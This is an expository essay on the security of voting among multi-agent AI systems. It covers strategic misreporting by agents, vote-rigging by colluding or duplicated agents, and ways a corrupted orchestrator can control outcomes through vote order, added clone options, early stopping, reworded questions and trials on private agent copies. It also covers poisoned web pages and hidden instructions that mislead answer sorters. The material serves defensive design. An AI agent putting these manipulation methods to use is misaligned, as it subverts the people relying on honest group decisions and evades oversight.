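If the agents represent departments with different wishes, there may be no right answer, and an agent may get a better result by misreporting its preferences. Suppose a third supplier, C, enters the contest, and ties go to the supplier that comes first in the alphabet. Three agents vote for A and three for B. The seventh prefers C, then B, then A. If it votes for C, A wins the tie, which is the worst outcome for that agent. If it votes for B, B wins by four to three. Conitzer and Walsh give a similar example with three voters in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*.

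A different tie-break would remove this opportunity, but others would remain. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that every significant voting system in which chance plays no role can reward a misreport, and Mark Satterthwaite published an independent proof in 1975. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, in the form that Conitzer and Walsh state, assumes at least three options, agents that may rank them in any order, and a rule that always returns exactly one winner without using chance. Such a rule must have at least one of these properties:

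- It is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed agent's favorite always wins.
- Some option can never win, whatever the ballots.
- In at least one situation, some agent gains by misreporting.

Most designers will find the first two unacceptable, which leaves the third. Rules that use chance can avoid all three, for instance by letting a randomly drawn agent decide, but they discard most of the votes or most of the options.

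The theorem guarantees only that there is some situation where an agent can gain by misreporting, and such situations could be rare. Conitzer and Walsh cite later work by Mossel and Rácz on rules that are not close to the unmanipulable ones. Under such rules, if the agents' rankings are random, the chance that somebody can gain by misreporting falls no faster than a fixed power of the number of agents and options. The chance can still shrink toward zero as the group grows, and for many rules it does when a single agent acts alone.

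The theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference among the answers. If the company asks whether B's software can restore its files overnight, an honest agent has a belief about the answer and no reason to hide it. Ai and colleagues likewise assume that language-model agents have no incentive to give wrong answers deliberately. This seems a fair starting point for factual questions, but a developer can easily give an agent preferences, for example by telling it to represent the finance department.

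Even an agent that only wants the group to be right may have a reason to misreport. Suppose the seventh agent thinks C is the right answer with probability 45%, B with 35% and A with 20%. It expects the others to split three to three between A and B, and their votes wouldn't change these estimates. A vote for C lets A win, while a vote for B raises the chance of a right answer from 20% to 35%, by the agent's own estimate. If it votes for B, the company won't learn that it considered C the most likely answer.

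Supplier B's two agents usually have no need to lie under plurality, where the option with the most first choices wins. Some rules that use full rankings give them a reason to lie, because they can also rank B's strongest rival last.

### Two options, or options on a line

With only two options, an agent can't gain by misreporting its preference under majority rule, because voting for the option it likes less can only help that option. Conitzer and Walsh also cite May's theorem that majority voting is the only rule for two options that treats agents alike, treats options alike and responds positively to added support. The difficulty is narrowing the choice to two options, because whoever picks the pair has already made part of the decision.

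Honest voting can also be safe with many options if they lie on a line, as prices and dates do. Each agent must have single-peaked preferences, meaning that it has a favorite point and likes other points less the further they lie from it on either side. Each agent reports only its favorite, and the median of the reports wins. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits Duncan Black's 1948 work with first showing that no agent can gain by lying under this rule.

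The seven departments that want budgets of 96, 98, 99, 100, 102, 103 and 109 show why. The median is 100. The department that wants 102 can't raise the median, because any report above 100 leaves it unchanged. It can only lower the median, by reporting a number below 100, which would move the result further from what it wants. The reverse is true for the departments below the median, and the one at 100 already gets the budget it wants. No department needs to know or guess what the others will report.

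*On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) identifies all the rules of this kind that treat agents alike and never choose an outcome when every agent would prefer another. Each rule adds some fixed ballots, fewer than the number of agents, to the agents' own ballots and takes the median. For example, a company that wants to favor thrift could add two fixed ballots at 95. The median of the nine ballots is then 99, and no department can gain by lying. The fixed ballots also make the result harder to manipulate, since an attacker now needs five of the seven agents, not four, to move it arbitrarily far. But whoever sets the fixed ballots can influence every decision.

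These guarantees depend on the agents' preferences, which a designer can't dictate. One department might want either the full service at 109 or the cheapest one at 96, and consider anything in between a waste. Conitzer and Walsh note that rejecting such ballots would only force those voters to misreport. Suppliers usually have no natural order. If the company must choose both a price and a contract length, it can take the median of each separately, but this is safe only if the price an agent prefers doesn't depend on the contract length.

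### Making manipulation hard to compute

An agent that could gain from casting a false ballot must first work out which false ballot would help it. In 1989 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested that the difficulty of this computation might protect an election. They considered a voter who knows all the other ballots and wants a particular option to win.

Under many voting rules, a voter can use a simple method to find a ballot that makes a favored option win, if one exists. As Conitzer and Walsh describe it, the voter ranks the favorite first, then fills each remaining place with any option that can go there without making the favorite lose. If no option fits a place, no ballot will work. The method works for plurality and for two common rules that use full rankings, Borda and Copeland. Borda gives an option one point for every option ranked below it on a ballot. Copeland compares the options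 in pairs and gives an option one point for each pair it wins by majority and half a point for each tie.

Instant runoff is harder to manipulate. It repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first choices and passes those ballots on to their next choice. In 1991 Bartholdi and Orlin proved that finding a successful false ballot under this rule is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the election's size unless P equals NP, which is still an open question. Needing to coordinate can also make manipulation harder. Under the Borda rule, the problem is easy for one manipulator but NP-hard for two who must coordinate their ballots.

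However, this protection applies to the hardest cases, and real elections are often easy to manipulate. There are only 6 ways to rank three suppliers and 120 ways to rank five, so a manipulator can try them all. Even for instant runoff, Conitzer and Walsh cite an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to 1.62ᵐ for m options, and 1.62ᵐ is only about 125 when m is 10. In experiments Walsh published in 2010, this algorithm often found manipulations quickly even with hundreds of options. An AI agent that can run code could use the same methods, so computational hardness probably offers less protection against agents than against people.

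Hiding the other ballots may be a better obstacle to manipulation. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit that trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information. The Borda rule was comparatively easy for them to exploit, and instant runoff was comparatively difficult. Secrecy may offer less protection among agents that run on the same model, since each could predict the others' ballots by considering how it would vote in their place.

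Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues designed a test of whether language models can find profitable false ballots when they see all the other votes. The test consists of 600 small elections in which a program tries every possible ballot, so the best result is known exactly. They report results for the program and other simple baselines, but not for language models.

### How many colluding ballots change the result

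The choice of voting rule can matter more than the size of the attack. Suppose twelve honest agents vote and supplier B adds colluding agents. In the first case, there are five suppliers, and all twelve honest agents rank A first and B second. In the second, there are three options: A's monthly plan, A's yearly plan and B. Six honest agents prefer the monthly plan, six prefer the yearly plan, and all twelve rank B last.

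Approval voting lets each agent approve as many options as it likes, and the option with the most approvals wins. For this rule, the table follows Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues in counting a ballot as honest when the agent approves the top half of its ranking, rounded up. Each number in the table is how many colluding ballots B needs to win without a tie.

| Rule | All rank A first and B second of five | A's supporters split between two plans, B last |
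|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 13 | 7 |
| Approval | 1 | 13 |
| Borda | 4 | 13 |
| Instant runoff | 13 | 13 |
| Copeland | 12 | 13 |

Plurality resists the attack well when the honest agents agree, but B needs only seven ballots when those agents split between two similar options. The Borda rule is instead vulnerable when the honest agents agree, because each honest ballot puts A just one point ahead of B, while each colluding ballot ranks A last and puts B four points ahead. Four colluders therefore outweigh twelve honest agents. More suppliers would make this worse, because a colluder could place more of them between B and A.

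Under approval voting, the result depends on how many options the honest agents approve. With five suppliers, each honest agent approves A, B and C, so A and B tie and a single colluding ballot decides the result. If the honest agents approved only their favorite, B would need 13 ballots in the first situation and seven in the second, the same as under plurality. A designer who uses approval voting should therefore tell the agents what approval means, for instance that an option meets a written minimum standard.

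Instant runoff and the Copeland rule do best in the table. Under the Copeland rule, twelve colluders that rank A last are enough to elect B in the first situation, because A then only ties with its four rivals, while B ties with A and beats the other three. Neither rule is safe in a close contest. In one example, five honest agents rank A, C, B in that order, four rank C, B, A, and three rank B, A, C. Under instant runoff, B drops out first, its ballots pass to A, and A wins by eight to four. If two colluders add ballots for B, C drops out first instead, its ballots pass to B, and B wins by nine to five. Under plurality, B would have needed three colluding ballots to win.

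Research on large random elections suggests that a worryingly small share of voters could change the result by colluding. Pritchard and Wilson, in *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules*, assume that every voter is equally likely to hold any ranking. The gaps between the options' scores then grow only with the square root of the number of voters, and so does the size of the coalition needed to close them. Among 10,000 voters, a coalition on the order of 100 could be enough. They also find that the smallest successful coalition promotes the runner-up, which is useful to an attacker that wants any result except the expected one.

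Random rankings are a poor model of agents that know something about the question. If 10,000 independent agents choose between two answers and are each right 70% of the time, the right answer leads by about 4,000 votes, and a hundred colluders won't change the result. Small coalitions are dangerous mainly when honest agents are almost evenly divided, because the question is either very hard or a matter of taste. A company can reduce this danger by treating a narrow result as undecided and investigating further, though an attacker could then use a few votes to cause delay.

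### Turning text into ballots

All of these rules count labels, but language models produce text. *The Consensus Trap* therefore includes an answer extractor, which pulls a final answer out of each response before the count. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* includes the same step in its definition of majority voting. A short program can extract the answer to a multiple-choice question by looking for a letter, but for an open question somebody has to decide which answers mean the same thing.

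Voting can work very well even when there are countless possible answers, as the arithmetic results of Choi and colleagues show. Numbers have an advantage, though, because agents tend to write them the same way but can express one diagnosis or recommendation in very different words. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) argues that voting breaks down when there are many possible answers, because agents rarely agree. If answers are spread evenly over 100 possible diagnoses, two agents will match about 1% of the time, plus a small allowance for the evidence they share. But competent agents don't spread their answers evenly. If each agent independently names the right disease 60% of the time, two will agree on it 36% of the time.

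Whoever sorts the agents' answers into options can decide the vote. Suppose two of the seven agents recommend supplier A's monthly plan, two recommend its yearly plan and three recommend B. If the sorter counts both plans as votes for A, A wins by four to three. If it counts them separately, B wins with three votes to two for each plan. Either choice can be reasonable, so a biased sorter doesn't need to falsify anything. It could also discard an inconvenient answer as unreadable.

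A language model that sorts answers has some of the same weaknesses as a summarizer, and can be misled by instructions hidden in the text. A designer can limit these weaknesses by asking each agent for a short final answer in a fixed format and showing the sorter only those answers, without the agents' names or arguments. Fixing the options before the agents answer is safer still, because a simple program can then count the votes, but it gives power to whoever writes the list. If the options must stay open, the company should set the rules for grouping in advance and keep the original answers next to the groups, so that anyone can check whether a different grouping would have changed the winner.

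## Control over the question, the options and the order of decisions

In many agent systems, the manager agent that splits up the task, called the orchestrator, also runs the vote. It writes the options, chooses the order in which it calls the agents, decides when to stop and breaks ties. If supplier B corrupts the orchestrator, B can win even if all seven purchasing agents vote honestly and the count is correct, and checking the ballots alone won't reveal the problem.

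### Choosing the order of votes

Suppose three agents rank three suppliers:

- Agent 1: A, B, C
- Agent 2: B, C, A
- Agent 3: C, A, B

Two of the three agents prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a majority cycle, in which every supplier loses to one of the others even though each agent's ranking is consistent. If the orchestrator first holds a vote between two suppliers and then puts the winner against the third, the supplier that enters last always wins. For example, A beats B and then loses to C. The orchestrator can make B win by starting with A against C.

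The orchestrator can even produce a result that every agent ranks below another available option. Suppose there is also an option D, which is A's software with a pointless surcharge, so each agent ranks D directly below A. The orchestrator first puts A against C, and C wins. B then beats C. Finally, D beats B, because agents 1 and 3 prefer A's software to B's even with the surcharge. The company pays the surcharge, although all three agents prefer the same software without it.

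If agents vote sincerely, an option that beats every other in a direct vote will win whatever order the votes are held in. The orchestrator can therefore change the result by reordering the votes only when there is a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Cycles are fairly rare in small groups. If three agents rank three options at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce one.

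A single language model can also have cyclic preferences. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo compare the answers of three models in pairs. Its choices were inconsistent on 4% to 8.5% of requests, most often when the three models were similarly good. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21% to 23%. The cycles disappeared when the researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged over all requests. Both judges date from 2023, so current models may do better. But an orchestrator that uses a knockout tournament to pick one draft is handling a single request, so it can't average over many.

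Cycles become normal when options vary in several ways at once. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) treats each option as a point in space, whose coordinates might be price and contract length. Each voter has a favorite point, prefers options closer to it, and votes sincerely in a series of majority votes between two options. Unless there is an unbeatable point, meaning that no other point can beat it in a majority vote, some series of votes leads from any point to any other. With two dimensions, an unbeatable point exists only if every line that divides the voters' favorite points in half passes through it, which is unlikely. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) shows that weaker assumptions are enough. If preferences are continuous and no two voters' preferences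 coincide locally, agendas can reach virtually any point, including points that everyone considers worse than some alternative.

Feld, Grofman and Miller showed that the power to set the agenda has limits in practice. Votes are much easier to steer toward the center of the space of options than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end somewhere near the middle. A human committee would also lose patience with a long, roundabout series of votes. That limit doesn't apply to software agents, and a program can run hundreds of votes without anyone watching.

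Agents that know the order can defend themselves by voting strategically. If the orchestrator announces A against B, with C to follow, agent 1 can see that A would lose to C, so it votes for B, which wins both rounds. This misreporting is useful here, though under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem designers can't fully prevent it. The orchestrator could respond with a different order, but it has less room to do this when there are many options. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* reports that, in earlier theory, an agenda setter has near-dictatorial influence over sincere voters and considerably less over strategic ones. But that theory covered only one type of agenda, and the setter regains influence under the wider range that parliaments use.

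### Splitting the options into groups

An orchestrator that can make agents vote on groups of options can change the winner even when majority preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose five agents are choosing between suppliers A, B and C. Two rank them B, A, C, two rank them C, A, B, and one ranks them A, B, C. A would beat B or C in a head-to-head vote by three to two. But the orchestrator first asks whether to buy from A or from one of the others. If each agent votes for the group that contains its favorite, A is eliminated by four votes to one, and B then beats C by three to two. If the first vote had been between C and the other two, A would have won.

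The orchestrator also has to know how agents judge a group of options. If the agents had voted to avoid their last choice, all five would have picked A in the first round.

Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, describe using an agenda to influence a real group's decision. They belonged to a large flying club that had to decide which aircraft to own. Discussion had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly and would decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda, so they arranged a series of votes that each divided the remaining fleets into groups. The club chose the fleet that Plott and Levine wanted.

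One meeting can't show what the club would have chosen under a different agenda, so they also ran committee experiments in a laboratory. They concluded that, in some circumstances, controlling the agenda can be enough by itself to control a decision, but they could not yet say how wide the range of those circumstances is.

In a later laboratory experiment, reported in Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, chairs who controlled the order of proposals arranged it in their own favor. The other members punished them only weakly, because chairs returned favors more often than ordinary members did.

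### Adding and removing options

The crudest way for an orchestrator to make supplier B win is to leave supplier A off the list. In 1992 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick asked how hard it is for a chair who knows every voter's preferences to make a favorite win by adding, removing or dividing up the options. Controlling a plurality vote by adding or removing options is NP-hard in general, but *Elections with Few Voters* shows that it can be easy when there are few voters, as in most groups of agents. It is also easy when there are few options. With five suppliers, only 16 possible lists include B, so an orchestrator can try them all.

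Adding an option attracts less attention than removing one. In *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, Tideman (1987) recalls running for class treasurer against Michelle and nominating Michelle's best friend, Charlotte. Tideman won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. He calls a group of options clones if no voter ranks an option from outside the group between them or level with one of them.

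Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues point out in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) that clones are especially easy to create when the options are drafts of a text, since anyone can submit a near-duplicate. In their example, which the table restates for twelve agents, A1 and A2 are two versions of one draft.

| Number of agents | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
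|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A1 | A2 | B | C |
| 2 | A2 | A1 | B | C |
| 4 | B | C | A2 | A1 |
| 3 | C | A2 | A1 | B |

Without A2, A1 would win a plurality vote with five first choices to B's four and C's three. Adding A2 takes two votes from A1, and B wins with four.

Under the Borda rule, which scores full rankings, the same clone helps A instead of hurting it. A1 and B tie at 13 points without A2. When A2 is added, it wins with 22 points to B's 17. An orchestrator that favors B would therefore duplicate A under plurality but try to duplicate B under Borda.

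### Voting on the reasons or on the conclusion

Suppose the company will buy supplier B's software only if it restores files overnight and fits the budget. Three agents judge both conditions and draw the conclusion that follows:

| | Restores overnight? | Fits the budget? | Buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Agent 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

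The company doesn't buy if the agents vote on the conclusion, but it does if they vote on the two conditions and a program draws the conclusion. Whoever chooses the procedure can therefore decide whether the company buys, even though every agent has reasoned correctly from its own beliefs.

This is the doctrinal paradox, which legal scholars first noticed in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, show the same pattern with three judges who must decide whether a valid contract existed and whether the defendant broke it. They also describe three workers who consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety device. Each worker would support the sacrifice only if all three conditions held, and each rejects a different condition, so all three oppose it. But each condition passes two to one, so a vote on the conditions would approve the sacrifice.

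List and Pettit prove that the problem isn't specific to majority voting. When the questions include two premises and their combination, no rule can do all of the following:

- accept every rational set of individual judgments
- treat all agents alike
- decide each proposition from the votes on that proposition alone, in the same way for all of them
- always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments

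Neither procedure is neutral, because voting on the conditions makes approval more likely whether or not the software deserves it. Suppose each of the three agents judges each condition correctly 70% of the time, independently. If B's software meets both conditions, voting on the conditions approves it 61.5% of the time, and voting on the conclusion approves it 48.5% of the time. If it meets one condition, voting on the conditions wrongly approves it 16.9% of the time, and voting on the conclusion does so 11.4% of the time. A corrupted orchestrator could defend voting on the conditions as more thorough, and could truthfully add that it approves good software more often.

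An orchestrator can also replace the question. Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, imagines a central bank chair who wants the board to predict inflation although a majority expects none. The chair drops that question and asks instead whether the economy will grow and whether growth would bring inflation. Different majorities say yes to each, and together the two answers imply inflation. Dietrich's analysis implies that almost all proposed rules for combining judgments are open to some manipulation of this kind.

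Orchestrators normally split tasks into subquestions, so this manipulation would be hard to notice. If different agents answer each subquestion, nobody votes on the conclusion, and the records won't show a conflict.

Even rewording a question can reverse the result. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models two versions of a game in which option A is always safe and B is safe only if enough others choose it too. Models chose B in 4.3% of trials when the wording stressed the individual's survival, and in 68.8% when it stressed that everyone could survive. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's rate rose only from 25% to 35%. The wordings also differed in what they told the models, since only the first said outright that choosing A guarantees survival, but an orchestrator could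 easily leave out such a sentence. The models had no contact with one another, so keeping agents apart doesn't protect a vote against a slanted question that all of them read.

### When to stop and how to break a tie

Calling every agent costs money, so some systems stop early. *EMS* (2026) describes one that calls agents in order of estimated reliability, to avoid paying for votes that can no longer matter. This is safe if the system stops only when the remaining agents can't change the result. With seven agents and two options, A and B, that means waiting for four matching votes, and the order then affects only the cost. If three matching votes were enough, an orchestrator could make B win by calling its three supporters first, even though the other four agents prefer A.

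It's more dangerous to let the orchestrator decide when to stop the voting as votes come in. Suppose each honest agent is equally likely to choose A or B. If voting always ends after seven votes, B wins half the time. An orchestrator that can stop earlier, as soon as B is ahead, can make B win 73% of the time without changing a vote or knowing in advance how anyone will vote.

Control over the length of a discussion also gives influence over the decision. In the experiments reported in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026), agents discuss for three rounds by default before they vote. An orchestrator that could choose the number of rounds during the discussion could stop when its favorite was ahead.

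Ties are common in small groups. If six agents choose between two answers and each independently has a 70% chance of being right, they tie on 18.5% of questions, and whoever breaks ties decides those questions. An odd number of agents prevents ties between two options, but with three options, seven agents can still split three, three and one.

Breaking ties at random is fairer, but Tideman notes that clones can distort the draw. If A ties with two versions of B and each has an equal chance, one version of B wins two times out of three. Tideman proposes drawing one voter at random and choosing the tied option that voter ranks highest.

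### Fixing the procedure in advance

Most of these attacks are easier if the orchestrator can see or guess the answers before it sets the procedure. Fixing the wording, options, order, voting rule and stopping rule before the agents answer makes them harder, but doesn't rule them out. *Strategic Partitioning and Manipulability in Two-Round Elections* (2026) analyzes a setter that must divide the options before seeing any ballots, and even that setter can look for the most favorable division. An orchestrator may also be able to run private copies of the agents on twenty versions of the question, then publish the version in which B wins. A human chair has no equivalent of this. To guard against it, the company should have someone other than the orchestrator write the question and the options, or at least record every run in a log that the orchestrator can't edit.

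Letting the agents propose options makes it harder to exclude an option. *Propose or Vote* (2025) describes a procedure in which any agent may make a proposal. If only one does, its proposal takes effect without a vote, and if none does, the outcome is chosen at random. Honest agents that stay silent therefore risk letting a compromised agent decide the outcome alone.

Clone-resistant rules protect against some added options, and Tideman shows that instant runoff is such a rule. In the twelve-agent example, instant runoff removes A2, then C, and A1 wins, as it would have without the clone. However, nine of the twelve agents prefer A2 to A1, so the rule has chosen the wrong version.

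Berker and colleagues therefore recommend a stricter standard, composition consistency, under which a rule must pick the best group of clones and then the best option within it, which gives A2. They show how to adapt any voting rule that treats options alike to meet this standard. But if even one agent ranks B between A1 and A2, the two are no longer clones and the guarantee doesn't cover them. None of these rules helps against duplicated agents, because those add votes rather than options.

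Tideman's own rule, ranked pairs, compares every option with every other, then accepts the results in order of their margins, largest first, skipping any that would contradict those already accepted. *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989) found that the rule resists clones in every case only with a particular tie-breaking method, so a designer who adopts the rule needs to adopt that method too.

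Randomizing the order of pairwise votes stops the orchestrator from choosing it, but a bad option can still win. In the surcharge example, D wins in 2 of the 24 possible orders. Collecting full rankings and comparing every pair is better, because it would show that every agent prefers A to D. The cycle between A, B and C would remain, with equal margins, so the group would still need a way to break the tie.

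The order in which agents read the options may also affect how they judge them. *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (2026) models voters who see options one at a time and may judge each in light of earlier ones. Giving each agent its own random order prevents the same option from always coming first, but in a group of seven, one option could still get the best position several times by chance.

To handle the doctrinal paradox, the company can decide in advance which vote counts but record both. If the two votes give different results, as in the table above, someone should look at why agent 1 thinks the software is over budget and agent 2 thinks it can't restore files overnight. The company can also test the wording by putting two equivalent versions of the question to separate copies of the agents. If the majority answer differs between the versions, the company should not rely on either result.

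## When agents share errors or one party runs many of them

Even a fair procedure can count the same judgment more than once. This can happen if the seven purchasing agents all run on one model, because they may all make the same mistake. It also happens if supplier B has registered three of the agents under different names, which gives B three votes.

### How much correlated votes are worth

Suppose N agents answer a question, and each vote scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let σ² be the variance of each score, and r the average correlation between two agents' scores. If r is 0, knowing whether one agent is right doesn't help you predict whether another is, and if r is 1, the agents are always right or wrong together.

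The variance of the total is the sum of N variances, each σ², and N(N − 1) covariances, which average rσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average vote:

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ²] / N² = (σ²/N) · [1 + (N − 1)r]

An average of M independent votes would have variance σ²/M. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives the effective number of votes:

M = N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

| Average correlation r | 7 agents | 15 agents | Any number of agents |
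|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 15 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 3.9 | at most 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | at most 1.7 |

As the group grows, M approaches 1/r. If the correlation r is 0.6, a company that doubles its group from seven agents to fourteen pays twice as much and gets almost no extra information.

The formula measures only variance, so two groups with the same number of effective votes can be wrong at different rates. Suppose two groups each have 15 agents that are right 70% of the time, with a correlation of 0.19. The formula gives both groups 4.1 effective votes. In the first group, all the agents copy a single answer on a random 19% of questions and answer independently on the rest, and the majority is right about 90% of the time. In the second, each agent is right 90% of the time on the easier half of the questions and 50% of the time on the harder half, and the majority is right 75%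 of the time. The formula also ignores bias, so it doesn't reflect that if every agent overestimates a price by 10, their average is also 10 too high.

### How often models make the same mistake

In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) applied this formula to teams of identical agents. They tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on mathematics, science and general knowledge. Thirty copies of one model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.53 independent agents. Enlarging a team from 2 copies to 30 raised the accuracy of its vote by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the test.

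The prompts asked for the answer before the reasoning, which probably made the copies more alike. Two models reasoned first anyway, and their votes improved by 7.2 and 2.8 points when the number of agents rose from one to 30. The other models' votes rose or fell by a point or less.

Mixing different models helped more, but the best team of five was worth about two independent agents and scored 83.2%, while its strongest member scored 86.8% alone. Mixing worked better for rough numerical estimates, where one model's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. When five small models from different developers combined such estimates, their error was 26% lower than the average member's and lower than that of any of the five alone.

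Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared far more models, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
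| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

When a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Different brand names are therefore weak evidence that models are independent.

Sharing a developer raised the agreement rate between two models by 6.6 points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm, after allowing for other differences, such as accuracy. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on HuggingFace, the only collection with that information. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the agreement rate was about 5 points higher on HuggingFace and 13.5 points higher on Helm. A company that replaces its agents with more accurate ones may therefore get fewer errors overall, but the remaining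 errors may be more similar.

Some of that similarity may come from faulty answer keys, since good models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a related effect in their estimation test, where the correlation between different models' errors fell from 0.63 to 0.41 when they removed questions with implausible reference answers.

The 60% on Helm is how often two models pick the same wrong option when both fail. It is not the r in the formula, because it doesn't measure how often they fail together. Two models could pick the same wrong option every time both fail, yet rarely fail on the same question.

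In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including more recent ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. The models answered 305 legal questions with four options each, without internet access. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905.

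In Manrique and colleagues' results, the vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost ten points above the average model's 75% or so, so their conclusion that voting doesn't help goes too far. The vote lost to the best model partly because it gave equal weight to models that scored below 60%. Fifteen independent voters with the same average accuracy would have reached about 98%, so correlation still did a lot of harm.

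They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the group "knows" the answers. But at least one of 15 random guessers would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions. The 98.4% is therefore weak evidence of what the models know, or of how much a better way of combining their answers could gain.

### One flaw can decide the vote

Shared errors make capture much easier. Suppose all seven agents would choose supplier A, and B plants a misleading web page that has a 10% chance of fooling any agent that reads it. If the agents respond independently, B gets the four votes it needs only 0.27% of the time. If they run on the same model and respond identically, B wins 10% of the time, about 37 times as often, because a page that fools one agent fools all seven. If the model is publicly available, B can also test many versions of the page on its own copy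 first, much as an orchestrator could test versions of the question.

The agents don't need to share a model for this to happen. Seven different models may all use the same search engine, read the same product database or rely on the same program to convert documents to text. A false entry in the database could then mislead all of them. Tests like the one on Colombian law can't reveal this weakness, because the models answer from memory. Errors that have a low correlation on ordinary test questions can therefore become very highly correlated under attack.

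A designer can look for such weaknesses by listing the model, data sources, tools and operator behind each agent, then counting how many votes would change if any one of these failed. If one database feeds five of the seven agents, an attacker may need to corrupt only that database, rather than four separate agents, to overturn a vote that would otherwise be unanimous.

### One party with many identities

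*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave that name to one party entering under many identities, and showed why such attacks are hard to prevent. A computer on an open network has only the others' messages to go on, so it can't determine whether two identities belong to one party.

The network can set a test that takes up most of a machine's capacity, such as a puzzle with a time limit, and accept one identity for each solution. But a party with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can solve ten puzzles and enter ten times. The network must also test everyone at once, or a single machine can retake the test repeatedly under new names.

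Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers doesn't stop one party from gaining many identities. If a newcomer needs only three members to vouch for it, a party that gets three identities through the test can use them to admit any number of others. If honest members test newcomers at different times, one machine can also pass each member's test under a different name.

Douceur also calculated that if a system tolerates a fraction φ of false identities, and each dishonest party can present g identities, the system tolerates only a fraction φ/g of dishonest parties. For example, a group that tolerates one false identity in three would tolerate only one dishonest party in thirty if each dishonest party could present ten identities.

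Resource tests seem especially unsuited to AI agents. A large company may have thousands of times the computing power of a small one, and a puzzle hard enough to limit the large company would exclude the small one.

### Voting rules that ignore extra ballots

A designer could instead accept that people will vote more than once and look for a voting rule that is false-name-proof, meaning that no voter can gain by casting extra votes, whether or not they match the first one. The designer will normally also want the rule to satisfy participation, meaning that no voter can gain by staying away.

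In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer worked out every rule that has both properties and treats all options alike, including rules that use chance. With some fixed probability, each of these rules ignores the ballots and picks an option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random. If every ballot ranks the same one higher, that option wins. If the ballots disagree, the rule flips a coin between the two.

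Suppose seven agents all rank three suppliers in the order A, B, C, and the designer sets the probability of ignoring the ballots to zero. The rule draws a pair that includes A two times out of three, so A wins with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. Now one agent changes its ranking to C, B, A. The agents then disagree about every pair, so a single dissenter is enough to give each supplier a 1/3 chance of winning. Extra copies of the dissenting agent would not change these probabilities.

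Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025) show that if voters may rank the options in any strict order, no rule that avoids chance can combine false-name-proofness and participation with equal treatment of all options. A non-random rule with the first two properties must therefore favor some option from the start. For example, the company could keep supplier A unless every ballot favors B. A single ballot for A would then block the switch, and extra ballots for B would not change that.

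When anyone can create identities for free, a voting rule can therefore do very little to reflect what most voters want. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, point out that this result assumes extra votes cost nothing, and consider what happens when they have a cost.

The right fee per identity depends on what is at stake. If the contract is worth $200,000 to supplier B and B needs ten extra votes to win it, each identity must cost more than $20,000 to make the attack unprofitable. A fee that high would drive away most honest agents. A $1,000 fee might be enough for minor decisions, or where the honest majority is so large that B would need hundreds of identities.

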